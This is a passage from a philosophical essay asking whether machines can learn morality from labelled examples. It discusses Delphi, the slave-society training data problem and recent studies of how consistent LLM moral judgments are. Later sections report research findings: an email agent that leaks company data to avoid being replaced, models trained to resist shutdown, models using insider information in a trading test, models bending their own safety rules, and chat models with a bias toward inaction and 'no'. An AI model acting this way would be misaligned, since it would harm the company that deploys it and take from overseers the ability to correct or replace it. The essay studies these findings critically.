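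Shaw and colleagues apply this guarantee to morality in response to the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, who had asked whether anyone could prove that a machine using statistical learning would do nothing morally wrong. They treat moral behaviour as a function from situations to actions. In an epidemic, for example, the situation might include how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the actions might include isolating patients or giving them an unsafe vaccine. If a model has *d* adjustable numbers with *k* possible settings each, it can represent at most kᵈ rules. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of kᵈ, which is *d* × ln *k*, and so roughly in proportion to the size of the model.

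Guarini's network has 792 connections if every unit in each layer connects to every unit in the next. With 256 possible settings for each connection, the formula requires about 88,000 examples. Guarini trained the network on 59, and it still generalised to new combinations of features, so the formula can require far more examples than a learner needs in practice. But as Shaw and colleagues point out, a learner that uses fewer examples has no guarantee unless we know more about the rules it is choosing from.

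They also concede that finding a suitable family of rules and collecting enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. This is a serious concession for a defender of premise 3, because people turned to examples when they could not write the rules.

The guarantee also treats all mistakes as equal. A program that is wrong about at most 5% of cases could be wrong about every case of a kind that comes up once in a thousand, and those might be the cases in which somebody dies. Arvan makes this objection in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* to the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, which measured how often their program agreed with ethicists. He argues that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included horrendous verdicts. He also thinks the test was too easy, since it included questions such as whether a car should take over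 from its driver to avoid a bale of hay.

### The tank photographs

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and in the same proportions. A well-known story illustrates what can happen if they don't. Yudkowsky tells it in *Magical Categories*, a blog post about teaching values to machines. He presents it as a parable that may or may not be fact, because he had never found an original source.

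In one version of a story about neural networks, the US Army wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and kept the rest for testing. The network classified all the test photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

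*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes an earlier version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which the tanks appear on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one. In this version, the researchers also discover the mistake themselves. Because the story changes so much between tellings, it is poor evidence that any of it happened.

Its logic is still sound. The researchers were careful to test the network on photographs it had never seen, but those photographs had the same flaw as the training set. Similarly, if trainers collected only harmful lies and set half of them aside for testing, a program that had learned "harming is wrong" would get a perfect score.

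Yudkowsky used the parable against a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Human happiness, recognised this way, would then be the basic value of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a tiny picture.

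Yudkowsky answered that telling a smiley face from a human face is easy, but that this doesn't determine whether the smiley face belongs in the category the machine is supposed to promote. A set of photographs labelled "smile" and "not a smile" fits both a category that includes tiny smiley faces and one that excludes them. We exclude them because we know the category's purpose, which the labels don't record. Yudkowsky uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the expectation that a simple word such as "smile" or "good" will convey all of this to the machine.

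Yudkowsky's argument shows that fitting every example doesn't guarantee that a learner will get unfamiliar cases right, but it doesn't show that the learner will usually get them wrong. A large body of text includes descriptions of masks, portraits and forced smiles, so a program trained on it has much more to go on than one trained on photographs of faces. Yudkowsky himself says the problem can be solved, though not with a quick patch.

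Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo is harder to answer. She was an American woman with severe brain damage, and whether to keep her alive became a famous legal dispute. Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. However many pictures it was given, the machine could not learn from them whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, and the considerations that divide us about her would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. People could not find the answer in old cases either. They had to argue about what makes killing wrong, and a learner that has only labels can't do that.

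### A training set from a slave society

The formula measures mistakes against the labels, so if the labels are wrong, a program that satisfies it will reliably be wrong too. Suppose a program learned from the verdicts of slave owners in a society that accepted slavery. Most of its examples would be sensible, such as verdicts against theft, murder and breaking promises. The program would learn these, but it would also learn that people may buy and sell slaves. More of the same examples would only make it more confident, and it would do well on any test that the same slave owners had marked.

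Averaging over many teachers does not help, because the slave owners all make the same mistake. Arvan argues more generally that a machine that learns from human behaviour will probably reproduce human moral failures, and perhaps magnify them. He mentions a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and genocidal speech from its users in less than a day.

Shaw and colleagues come close to accepting this result. They want an untrained machine to be able to adopt the moral laws of any society, and they argue that we shouldn't hold machines to standards that people don't meet. But some children in slave societies grew up to oppose slavery even though they also learned from bad teachers, so people can go beyond the verdicts they were taught. We should expect a machine with moral intelligence to be able to do the same.

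The design that Shaw and colleagues propose could make this harder. They suggest a network of machines that learn from each other and from people until their moral views converge. Each machine decides how much to trust another agent by checking whether its actions look moral according to the machine's own current principles. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

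new odds = old odds × (chance that a moral agent would do this ÷ chance that an immoral agent would)

Suppose a machine in a slave society starts with 50% trust in a stranger, meaning odds of 1 to 1 that she is acting morally, and then sees her help a slave escape. By the machine's standards, a moral agent would do this with probability 0.1 and an immoral one with probability 0.6. The odds fall to 0.1/0.6, or 1 to 6, and trust falls to about 14%. If she helps a second slave, the odds fall to 1 to 36, and trust to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but Shaw and colleagues say that a machine could ignore an agent altogether if it judged that agent fully immoral. The machines would then converge on the slave owners' views and learn nothing from the abolitionist.

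### Marius's question

A more hopeful reply is that wrong verdicts tend to conflict with right ones, so a learner that checks its verdicts for consistency could discover its teachers' mistakes. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give the most developed account of how people do this in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012), where they call it moral consistency reasoning.

In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) retells other authors' main example, from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses at the door of a Norwegian family. The mother admires him, but she knows the Nazis will murder her family if they find him there, and she reluctantly decides they must give him up. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone surrendering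 Marius revolts her. She finds no relevant difference between the two young men, so she changes her mind and the family helps Jan.

Her two verdicts did not contradict each other logically, since they were about different people. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, because if the two cases were one and the same, they would lead to actions that exclude each other. Paulo describes the reasoning in five steps, using Peter Singer's argument about famine:

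1. We react quickly to two cases. We think we must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins our clothes, but that we may buy luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad.
2. We notice that the cases are similar and our reactions are different. We may suggest that distance explains this, and check whether distance seems to matter in itself.
3. If it doesn't, the inconsistency bothers us and we want to remove it.
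4. We either give up the less tenable verdict or look for another relevant difference, for instance that many other people could help the starving child.
5. If we propose a new difference, we test it on a new case. Singer adds bystanders to the pond who could help but do nothing. If we still think we must save the child, the presence of other people can't be what excuses us from feeding the starving one.

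Consistency reasoning is a realistic description of how people change their minds, and it could give a machine something that labels alone don't provide. Kumar and May argue in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that it can bring about progressive changes in attitudes to charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. How much it has contributed to moral progress in history is still disputed.

However, in step 4 we should give up the less tenable verdict, and we can't tell which one that is from consistency alone. Campbell notes that the mother could have answered that a family in Oslo would have to surrender Marius too, despite her love for him. That answer would also have been consistent. She changed her mind about Jan because she was much more certain about Marius.

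Suppose the slave society's training set contains 900 cases in which an owner sells the child of a slave, all labelled permissible, and 100 in which someone seizes and sells the child of free parents, all labelled wrong. These verdicts are logically consistent as long as being a slave counts as a relevant difference. Shaw and colleagues propose a checker that extracts logical statements from a neural network and flags contradictions between them, but it would find none here. To flag these verdicts, it would need a further statement that a child's legal status is irrelevant, which the slave owners deny.

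Adding that statement creates a conflict, so a program has to change some of its verdicts. One natural method is to change as few as possible, in which case the program would keep the 900, reverse the 100, and conclude that anyone may sell any child. Shaw and colleagues also recommend a preference for simple principles, but that would not help, because "anyone may be sold" is as simple as "nobody may be sold". A programmer could make the program give more weight to the verdicts that people feel most certain about, but slave owners could be just as certain about their property as about their children.

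The slave owner can also take the other route in step 4 and cite a relevant difference, such as race. Campbell and Kumar's method tests a proposed difference by asking whether it seems to matter, and race may well seem to matter a great deal to people raised in that society. Paulo notices a related weakness in the story of Jan. The mother could easily see Jan as one of her own people because he was a fellow Norwegian, and Paulo says the reasoning might have turned out differently without this bond.

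### What would people say if they knew more?

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a program that would go beyond consistency and predict the judgments people would make if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. Their test case is a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient should receive a dead donor's kidney. He had no time to read the patients' charts, was still groggy, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

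As in the method that Sinnott-Armstrong had helped to design with Conitzer, an algorithm learns from people's judgments of cases described by their features. Here the public and medical staff first say which features should affect who gets a kidney and which should not, and people then choose between pairs of patients. The new part is the correction, which deals with each source of error separately:

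| Source of error | How the researchers would detect it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give people different amounts of information and measure how their choices change |
| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether a feature gains weight only in the complicated cases |
| Bias | Hide features such as race, then check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney |

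The last check is necessary because a program that isn't given a patient's race might instead use a postal code, which can reveal much the same information.

The idea of correcting for ignorance comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they take to confirm this.

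Their method answers part of the objection about wrong labels, because it could show the surgeon that his choice at three in the morning differs from the one he would make when rested and informed. They call their experiments for detecting these errors rough suggestions, and had not tested all of them. They also say it is hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. If a feature matters more to someone when six other features are present, he may be confused or may have noticed that the other features change its significance, as particularists would expect.

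Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards, and they accept that even informed, rational and impartial judges could be mistaken. Their method can remove the influence of race from decisions about who gets a kidney because most people in their surveys agreed that race should not count. But in the slave society, slave owners would have said that race or legal status should count, so the program would have had no bias to correct.

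Correcting ignorance might have achieved more. Some defences of slavery relied on false beliefs about what enslaved people could think and feel, and some people who held those beliefs might have changed their minds if they had learned the truth. But many owners lived alongside the people they enslaved and already had plenty of evidence, so more information would probably not have been enough to change their minds.

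The most effective correction would have been to ask the slaves. The people whose verdicts counted accepted slavery, and a survey of everyone would have put the disagreement into the training set. But the researchers would first have had to decide that slaves were among the people worth asking, and a program trained only on the owners' labels could not have made that decision for them.

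## How consistently do today's language models judge?

Anyone who trains a program on people's verdicts has to decide which people to ask. Delphi, the neural network for everyday moral judgments, is the largest direct trial of premise 3 because it learned from 1.7 million judgments. Those judgments came mainly from educated white Americans who do small online tasks for pay.

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021. A user typed in a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a verdict, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe its training in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the later journal version of their paper. They started with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. They used a version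 with extra training on common-sense questions, because a program can't judge whether a child may poke a coin into a socket without some information about electricity. Then they trained it on moral judgments pooled from four existing collections.

Delphi's developers tried to teach it consistency directly. From the statement "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" they generated its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the first and reject the second. They also varied punctuation, capital letters and word endings so that Delphi would learn to ignore those differences.

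Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of cases outside its training data. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, agreed on 60.2%, and GPT-4, from 2023, on 79.5%. The comparison favours Delphi, because only Delphi had been trained on judgments from the same source. When the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%, so a large part of the gap was probably due to missing information about the sort of answer these crowdworkers give.

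In one experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on a thousandth of its 1.7 million examples, fewer than 2,000 cases, and 93.2% when trained on all of them. A thousand times more examples only about halved the error, from 13.1% to 6.8%, so much of Delphi's ability probably came from the text T5 had already been trained on. The choice of examples also mattered. A model trained on a mixture of bare acts ("speaking") and qualified ones ("speaking loudly in a library") scored 89.7%, while a model trained on bare acts alone scored 87.1% with seven times as many examples.

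### Good reversals and bad ones

Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". The verdict changed to "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, but was "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. These reversals are reasonable because the added detail matters each time. The researchers wrote 259 situations with added context of this kind. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time.

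Other reversals were plainly faults. *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021), a New York Times report, describes a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil. Delphi's answers were that he should not kill one person to save another, should kill one to save 100, and should not kill one to save 101. People disagree about how many lives, if any, would justify a killing, but no threshold allows it for 100 and forbids it for 101. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) gives a pair of cases in which only the listener's religion changes. Telling a Christian that God does not exist was "okay", and telling a Muslim the same was "wrong".

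Critics did not always distinguish inconsistent reversals from coherent ones. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* mocks Delphi's views on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The limit is absurdly high, but the pattern is coherent, since Delphi never rated a larger sum acceptable after rating a smaller one wasteful.

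| Change to the case | Should it reverse the verdict? | Did Delphi's verdict reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear, now to save a child | yes | yes |
| Killing one person to save 101 instead of 100 | no | yes |
| Denying God's existence to a Muslim instead of a Christian | no | yes |
| Spending $15 billion on presents instead of $15 | yes | yes |

A test of moral consistency has to include changes that should alter the verdict as well as changes that shouldn't, because a program that labelled every act wrong would pass a test made only of the second kind. A contrast set supplies the first kind by pairing a test case with a slightly altered version that has a different correct answer, such as reading a friend's diary in secret and reading it at her request. A model that has merely learned to condemn sentences containing "diary" will get only one of the two right. In 2024 researchers built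 a contrast set for Moral Stories, one of the collections used to train Delphi. SaGE, a measure from the same year, rewords a question and compares the rules of thumb behind a model's answers to check that they stay consistent. The older ETHICS dataset, from 2021, mostly scores verdicts on clear-cut scenarios one at a time, so a model can do well on it without being consistent.

Jiang and colleagues ran a large test of whether an irrelevant change, the group of people named, affected Delphi's judgments. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every statement Delphi rejected as a sign of bias. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell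 to 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them, since the original wording can be read either way.

More examples helped here too. The researchers collected corrected verdicts on about 78,000 questions that the public had asked Delphi, many of them about race and gender, and retrained the model on them. Its error on the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This gives premise 3 some support, although the researchers could choose the right examples only because the public had already found so many failures.

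### Can an average be a morality?

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that no improvement in accuracy would make a system like Delphi safe. They object partly because the examples in the data are snippets with hardly any context, and many are not about morality. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", for instance, though doing so is unhealthy rather than unethical.

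Their main objection is that Delphi's makers call it a description of what people think, yet it issues verdicts on what people ought to do. A little mathematics shows why the two come apart. Suppose 70% of labellers call an act wrong and 30% call it fine. If a program gives "wrong" a probability of *p*, the usual training method charges it an average penalty of

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the program towards reproducing the poll. If it then outputs the likelier answer, it turns "most of these people think so" into "it's wrong".

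Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They think treating morality this way is a category error, because a moral question has no single answer that anyone can check. They overstate the point, since they also say that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people accept it, which makes sense only if a majority can be wrong. Their objection is stronger as a claim about evidence. The organisers could weigh the ox, but there is no similar check for a moral question, so nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the average is close to the truth.

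They also point out that a collection of diverse moral views will contain contradictions. Averaging does not reliably remove these, and it can even create one where no individual had any. Imagine three labellers who consider whether a tactful remark is wrong:

| | Is the remark a lie? | Is lying always wrong? | Is the remark wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
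| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three is consistent, but their majority views contradict each other: the remark is a lie, lying is always wrong, and the remark isn't wrong. Delphi's training data mixed general statements with particular cases, so a program that matched the majority perfectly could learn this sort of contradiction.

The remaining objections are political. Talat and colleagues argue that societies improve their morality through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, and that people can't have that disagreement with a program. Nobody is accountable for the program's verdicts either, since the crowdworkers never saw the new cases. These are good reasons not to let Delphi decide anything important, but they don't show whether it has learned to judge well.

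Delphi's makers now accept part of this criticism. In the journal version, they write that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions, and that principles are needed to correct training on examples. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments, but by 1971 thought principles of justice should also correct those judgments.

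The team behind Delphi, the largest attempt to teach morality by example, ended up adding written rules. Their hybrid system breaks a case into parts and rephrases it several ways. For "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on its rewordings and on "achieve a greater good" alone. It adds verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", and marks every pair that conflicts. An algorithm then looks for the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest logical constraints. Here it discards the favourable verdict on the greater good, and the final answer is negative. The gain was modest, as the hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on questions that users had designed to make it fail but 2% worse on ordinary ones.

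### What current models learn from

Current chatbots would be a poor test of premise 3 even if their verdicts were perfect, because labelled verdicts are a small part of their training. They first learn to predict general text, which includes moral argument, advice columns and novels. Developers then train them on human preferences, usually by showing people two responses and asking which is better. Many developers also use written principles. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to a list of principles.

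Only the preferences resemble labelled examples, and by themselves they contain little information about morality. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a person may prefer one response to another for several unrelated or conflicting reasons, which the recorded choice does not show. The problem of the harmful lies therefore also occurs in the data that companies actually use.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, tested what labelled moral examples contribute. They used a theory that sorts moral concerns into a few foundations, such as fairness and respect for authority. Their data put "kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" under the same foundation, although the sentences have almost nothing in common. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify the foundation,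 and it did much better on its training cases than on new ones. Increasing the training set from 1,000 cases to 210,000 did not improve accuracy on new cases in one of their two collections, and barely improved it in the other. On a comparison task, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, accuracy climbed towards 100%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that such models handle a new moral case well only if the training set contained one with a similar meaning. If they are right, the models generalise to cases with similar descriptions, whereas premise 3 requires them to generalise to cases that are morally similar. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and Delphi improved with more data, most of it from one of the same collections. The two results may be compatible, since Delphi had to predict verdicts and BERT had to identify the concern behind them, which could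 be harder to learn.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a larger model from 2023, to write out a judgment for each situation. Training it to name the moral foundation first doubled the overlap between its wording and that of the reference judgments, from 0.23 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, but the result suggests that a learner benefits from some indication of why a verdict is right.

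### Does rewording a case change the verdict?

In a 2025 study in PNAS, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to chat models, including GPT-4o, and to a large sample of people. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might tell a user not to report a colleague when asked "should I report him?", and not to keep quiet when asked "should I keep quiet?". The final training that turns models into chatbots is the likely cause, because models without it did not show these biases in the same way.

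In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers to moral dilemmas. They concluded that earlier claims about language models' moral preferences, based on such questions, were untenable.

Later tests are more favourable, at least for simple rewording. van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on personal conflicts. Changes to the surface of a story reversed 7.5% of the verdicts. Rewording added little inconsistency, since the models disagreed with their own earlier answers in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same question again.

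Retelling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3% of the verdicts. Not every reversal is clearly a fault, because someone who hears about a quarrel from one side may reasonably suspect that the narrator has left something out. But a model that simply sides with whoever tells the story is giving different verdicts on the same facts, and a count of reversals can't distinguish this from reasonable suspicion. The reversals were most common in morally ambiguous cases, where people would often disagree too.

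*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer models in May 2026, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Ten of its scenarios came in two wordings. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on both wordings of all ten, with or without reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so on nine in each mode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on ten without reasoning and nine with it. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

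The same paper varied demographic details in ten other scenarios. With reasoning, the number of scenarios in which the verdict depended on these details fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. Reasoning may therefore help a model disregard who the people are, although the test does not show which group received the harsher verdict.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reached a similar result on wording in a larger test. It asks models to choose between protecting a living creature and protecting an object. In one case, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and only one can go under the awning first. Across 262 reworded questions, four models showed no reliable change in how often they put the living creature first. This suggests that the overall tendency is stable, but it doesn't show that individual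 verdicts stayed the same, because the rate would also be unchanged if rewording moved 20 verdicts towards the living creature and 20 towards the object.

Two other recent papers found much greater instability. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept the scenarios fixed, varied only the framing of the prompt and looked for contradictions within a single school of ethics. The rate of contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78%.

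*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) examines what models do instead of the verdicts they give. In its test scenario, a model that trades shares can use inside information, and four of the models sometimes did. The researchers changed irrelevant details and measured the effect with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If a model used the information in 25% of trials under one wording and 75% under another, with equally many trials of each, V would be 0.5. Changing the name of the manager or the stock gave a V between 0.11 and 0.16. Changing the wording and sentence structure gave a V above 0.53, so phrasing strongly influenced whether these models used the inside information.

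Three models from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, did not use the inside information in any of 27,000 altered trials. According to the paper, their training may have given them a stable disposition against insider trading, or it may have taught them to recognise this published scenario and refuse. A test with the same structure but an unfamiliar subject would help decide between these explanations.

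The evidence suggests that rewording a short, clear case seldom changes a current model's verdict more than chance would. Models are much less consistent when the case is ambiguous, when the framing carries social cues, or when they have to act during a long task, which are also the situations where a person with good judgment is most useful.

### Examples, and the reasons for them

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained no moral statements. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests in the training examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

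Examples can evidently teach a model something much broader than the behaviour in them, and the context that explains the behaviour affects what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports that the effects of training in beneficial traits also spread to other subjects and held up against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Developers might do better to state the reasons behind the examples they use for training. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, examples of good conduct with ethical reasons worked far better than examples without them. Kutasov and colleagues also tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look very different from the test, where the model itself faces temptation. Yet three million tokens (words or pieces of words)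 of such advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in a separate audit.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. For the best advice, Claude had also rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, misconduct rose to 19%. The rewriting may have added better reasons, improved the advice itself, or both.

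In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American things. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations.

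Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data. Documents explaining the intended values, followed by examples of good conduct, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples with step-by-step reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, this second method matched the first on Qwen3-32B, so explanations may partly serve to reduce the number of examples needed.

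They also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. One set of documents gave five rules without explanation, another explained the values behind the same rules, and a third divided them into many narrower rules. Explanations and narrower rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to prevent models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such cases fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules.

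*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the idea on much smaller Qwen models, with about four billion weights, by training them to put final answers in a box, to show concern for animals, or to resist being shut down. Training on the reason for a behaviour again carried over to new situations better than training on examples alone. Explanations help a model extend whatever its trainers teach, including behaviours with no moral merit, such as resisting shutdown or liking American cheese. So they would presumably have helped the slave owners' program as well.

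## Is reasoning from cases more than recognising similar ones?

Explanations also matter in court, where they limit which later cases a decision applies to. Judges normally give reasons for their decisions, and lawyers in later cases argue about what those reasons cover. One side claims that the new case is like the old one in the respect that mattered. The other may distinguish the old case, arguing that a relevant difference means the court shouldn't follow it. Occasionally a court overrules an earlier decision, holding that it was wrong.

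Critics of premise 3 can object that reasoning from cases takes more than recognising similar ones. A program trained on verdicts may recognise that two cases are alike, but people who reason from cases also state which similarities matter, defend that choice against alternatives, and sometimes reject the old verdict.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, it is unclear why similarity between two situations gives anyone a reason to treat them the same way. Goodman's point that any two things are alike in some respect makes this harder to explain.

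### Casuistry

Casuistry is the best-known tradition of case-based reasoning in ethics. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) associates the word with theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries, who analysed the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory. Blaise Pascal ruined casuistry's reputation in the 1650s by mocking Jesuit casuists for finding excuses for almost any sin.

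The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, or reasoning from cases, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s for a US national commission on research with human subjects. The commissioners came from different religions and professions, and they agreed about particular kinds of experiment much more readily than about the principles behind those judgments. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that we are often surer of our verdicts on cases than of any theory that justifies them. A casuist therefore starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody seriously disputes it, and changes the circumstances little by little until the verdict becomes doubtful.

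One of their historical examples is usury. Medieval theologians condemned charging interest on loans, and the clearest case was a rich man who profits from lending to a desperate neighbour. Later casuists considered a merchant who gives up profit by taking money out of his business to make a loan. Many of them decided that he could ask for compensation, because he was only making good a loss and not gaining at his neighbour's expense, which was what made usury wrong.

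A program that sorted loans by their obvious features could easily group the merchant with the usurer, since both lend money and ask for more back. The casuists separated them by stating what was wrong with usury. Pascal's complaint about casuistry still has force, because an ingenious person can usually describe a wrong in a way that excuses a friend or a client, so the method needs opponents who will test the description on other cases.

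### The violinist

Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) contains probably the most famous moral analogy in modern philosophy. You wake up in a hospital bed beside an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to save him, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours. He will die if you unplug yourself now, but he will recover if you stay connected for nine months.

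Thomson was attacking the common argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person, every person has a right to life, and that right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens to her body. She accepted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person. But the violinist is a person too, so the same reasoning would forbid you to unplug yourself from him, and most readers think you may. Thomson explained this by arguing that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, even if you need it to survive.

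The two situations have few surface features in common, since pregnancy does not involve kidnappers, musicians or kidney disease. Thomson chose the few similarities that matter to the argument she was attacking, and designed the rest of the story so that our opinions about abortion would not affect our reaction to it.

Mary Anne Warren, who also defended abortion, tried to distinguish the case in 1973, arguing that you did nothing to make the violinist depend on you. The analogy therefore works for pregnancy after rape, but a woman who had sex voluntarily, knowing that she might become pregnant, may be partly responsible for her situation. Warren tested this difference with a new story. Suppose you had freely joined the music lovers' society, knowing that its members draw lots whenever a violinist falls ill and that the loser has to save him. You lose, and the society kidnaps you. Warren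 thought you would now have at least some reason to stay connected.

Thomson had anticipated this kind of reply. If you open a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, he has no right to stay, even though you opened the window voluntarily and knew that burglars exist. The two invented cases therefore suggest different conclusions about responsibility. A defender of Warren has to explain how the burglar differs from the violinist, for example that the burglar is to blame for being in the house. But Thomson also imagined an innocent intruder, a seed that drifts in through a faulty window screen and grows into a person in your carpet.

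Philippa Foot distinguished the violinist from the fetus in another way in "Killing and Letting Die" (1984). She argued that the violinist is already dying and you stop saving him if you unplug yourself, whereas the fetus is in no danger until an abortion starts the sequence that kills it. Guarini made a similar distinction between killing and letting die when he labelled his training cases, so his network learned one side's conclusion without the argument for it.

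Each of these philosophers did more than notice a similarity between cases. Warren claimed that a particular difference matters, and her claim could have failed the test she set for it. But every test ended with a reaction to another case, such as the feeling that you may throw the burglar out. The philosophers could not have argued without such reactions, which a trained program might be able to supply.

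### What one decision commits you to

The philosopher John Horty has worked out precisely how an earlier decision can bind later courts while leaving them room to distinguish it. He built on Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), which argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case. Later courts have to treat that decision as correct, but it does not create a rule in the way a statute does. In Horty's reason model, a decision ranks the reason the court gave above the reasons on the losing side. Later courts may decide as they like, provided they don't contradict earlier rankings.

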